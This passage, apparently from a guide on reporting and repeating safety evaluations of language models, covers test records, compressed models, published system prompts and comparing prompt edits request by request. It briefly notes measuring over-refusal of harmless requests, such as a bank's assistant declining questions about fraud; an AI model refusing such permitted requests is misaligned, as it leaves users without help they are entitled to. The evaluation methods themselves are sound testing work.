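| Requests | The harmful and harmless sets, and their position in the conversation |
| Judge | The model, its full prompt, and the results of a check by hand |
| Results | Counts for every cell, not only rates or averages |

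A version name alone may not identify the model that was tested. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's developer page for the model, says that customers can lock in a particular snapshot, but it lists only the undated name "gpt-6-astra". Reporting the test date at least lets readers match a result to OpenAI's announced changes.

Test records should include the model's numerical precision because compressed copies of a model can behave differently. Struppek and colleagues ran most models at 16 bits but DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking at 4 bits, so part of the difference between models in their results may come from compression. Checking a compressed model's general ability isn't enough to show that it is still safe. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) argues this and measured refusals, truthfulness and bias separately from general knowledge for 51 combinations of model and compression.

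Publishing the system prompt helps outsiders rebuild a configuration. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the app's prompt, dated 1 September. The rebuilt configuration will still be approximate, because the leaked prompts that Patsakis and colleagues studied contained much more text about tools than the published ones.

### Repeating the tests after a change

A host that updates its serving software should first check that the model still receives the right tokens, which takes one sample conversation and no judge. If the host uses only the developer's template, it then needs to run 12 of the 36 cells, or 10,740 replies to harmful requests. Running the same requests on a reference copy of the model shows whether a bad result comes from the host or from the model.

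An operator on a hosted API often has only one configuration to test, with one system prompt, fixed sampling settings and no prefills. Testing it takes 895 replies to harmful requests and 1,250 to harmless ones, few enough to repeat after every edit to the prompt. The operator should also add harmless requests from its own customers, since XSTest results are weak evidence of whether a bank's assistant still answers questions about fraud.

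Because both runs use the same requests, the operator can compare them one request at a time. Suppose that, with one reply per request, the old prompt produced 4 harmful answers out of 179 and the new one produces 12. Nine requests went from a harmless answer to a harmful one, and one went the other way. If the edit had made no difference, each of those ten changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as nine to one would happen only about 2% of the time. The edit therefore probably made harmful answers more common. Running the old prompt again on the same day helps rule out the possibility that the provider changed something between the two runs.

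Developers often change a system prompt after testing a model. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) shows a version of the app's prompt dated 9 November, more than three months after the system card's tests. Some of the new text only updates a list of products, but an outsider can't tell from the card whether its figures still hold. *RADE* recommends that reports on deployed systems include what changed after each update, and a developer could do this by publishing a new row of results with each new prompt.
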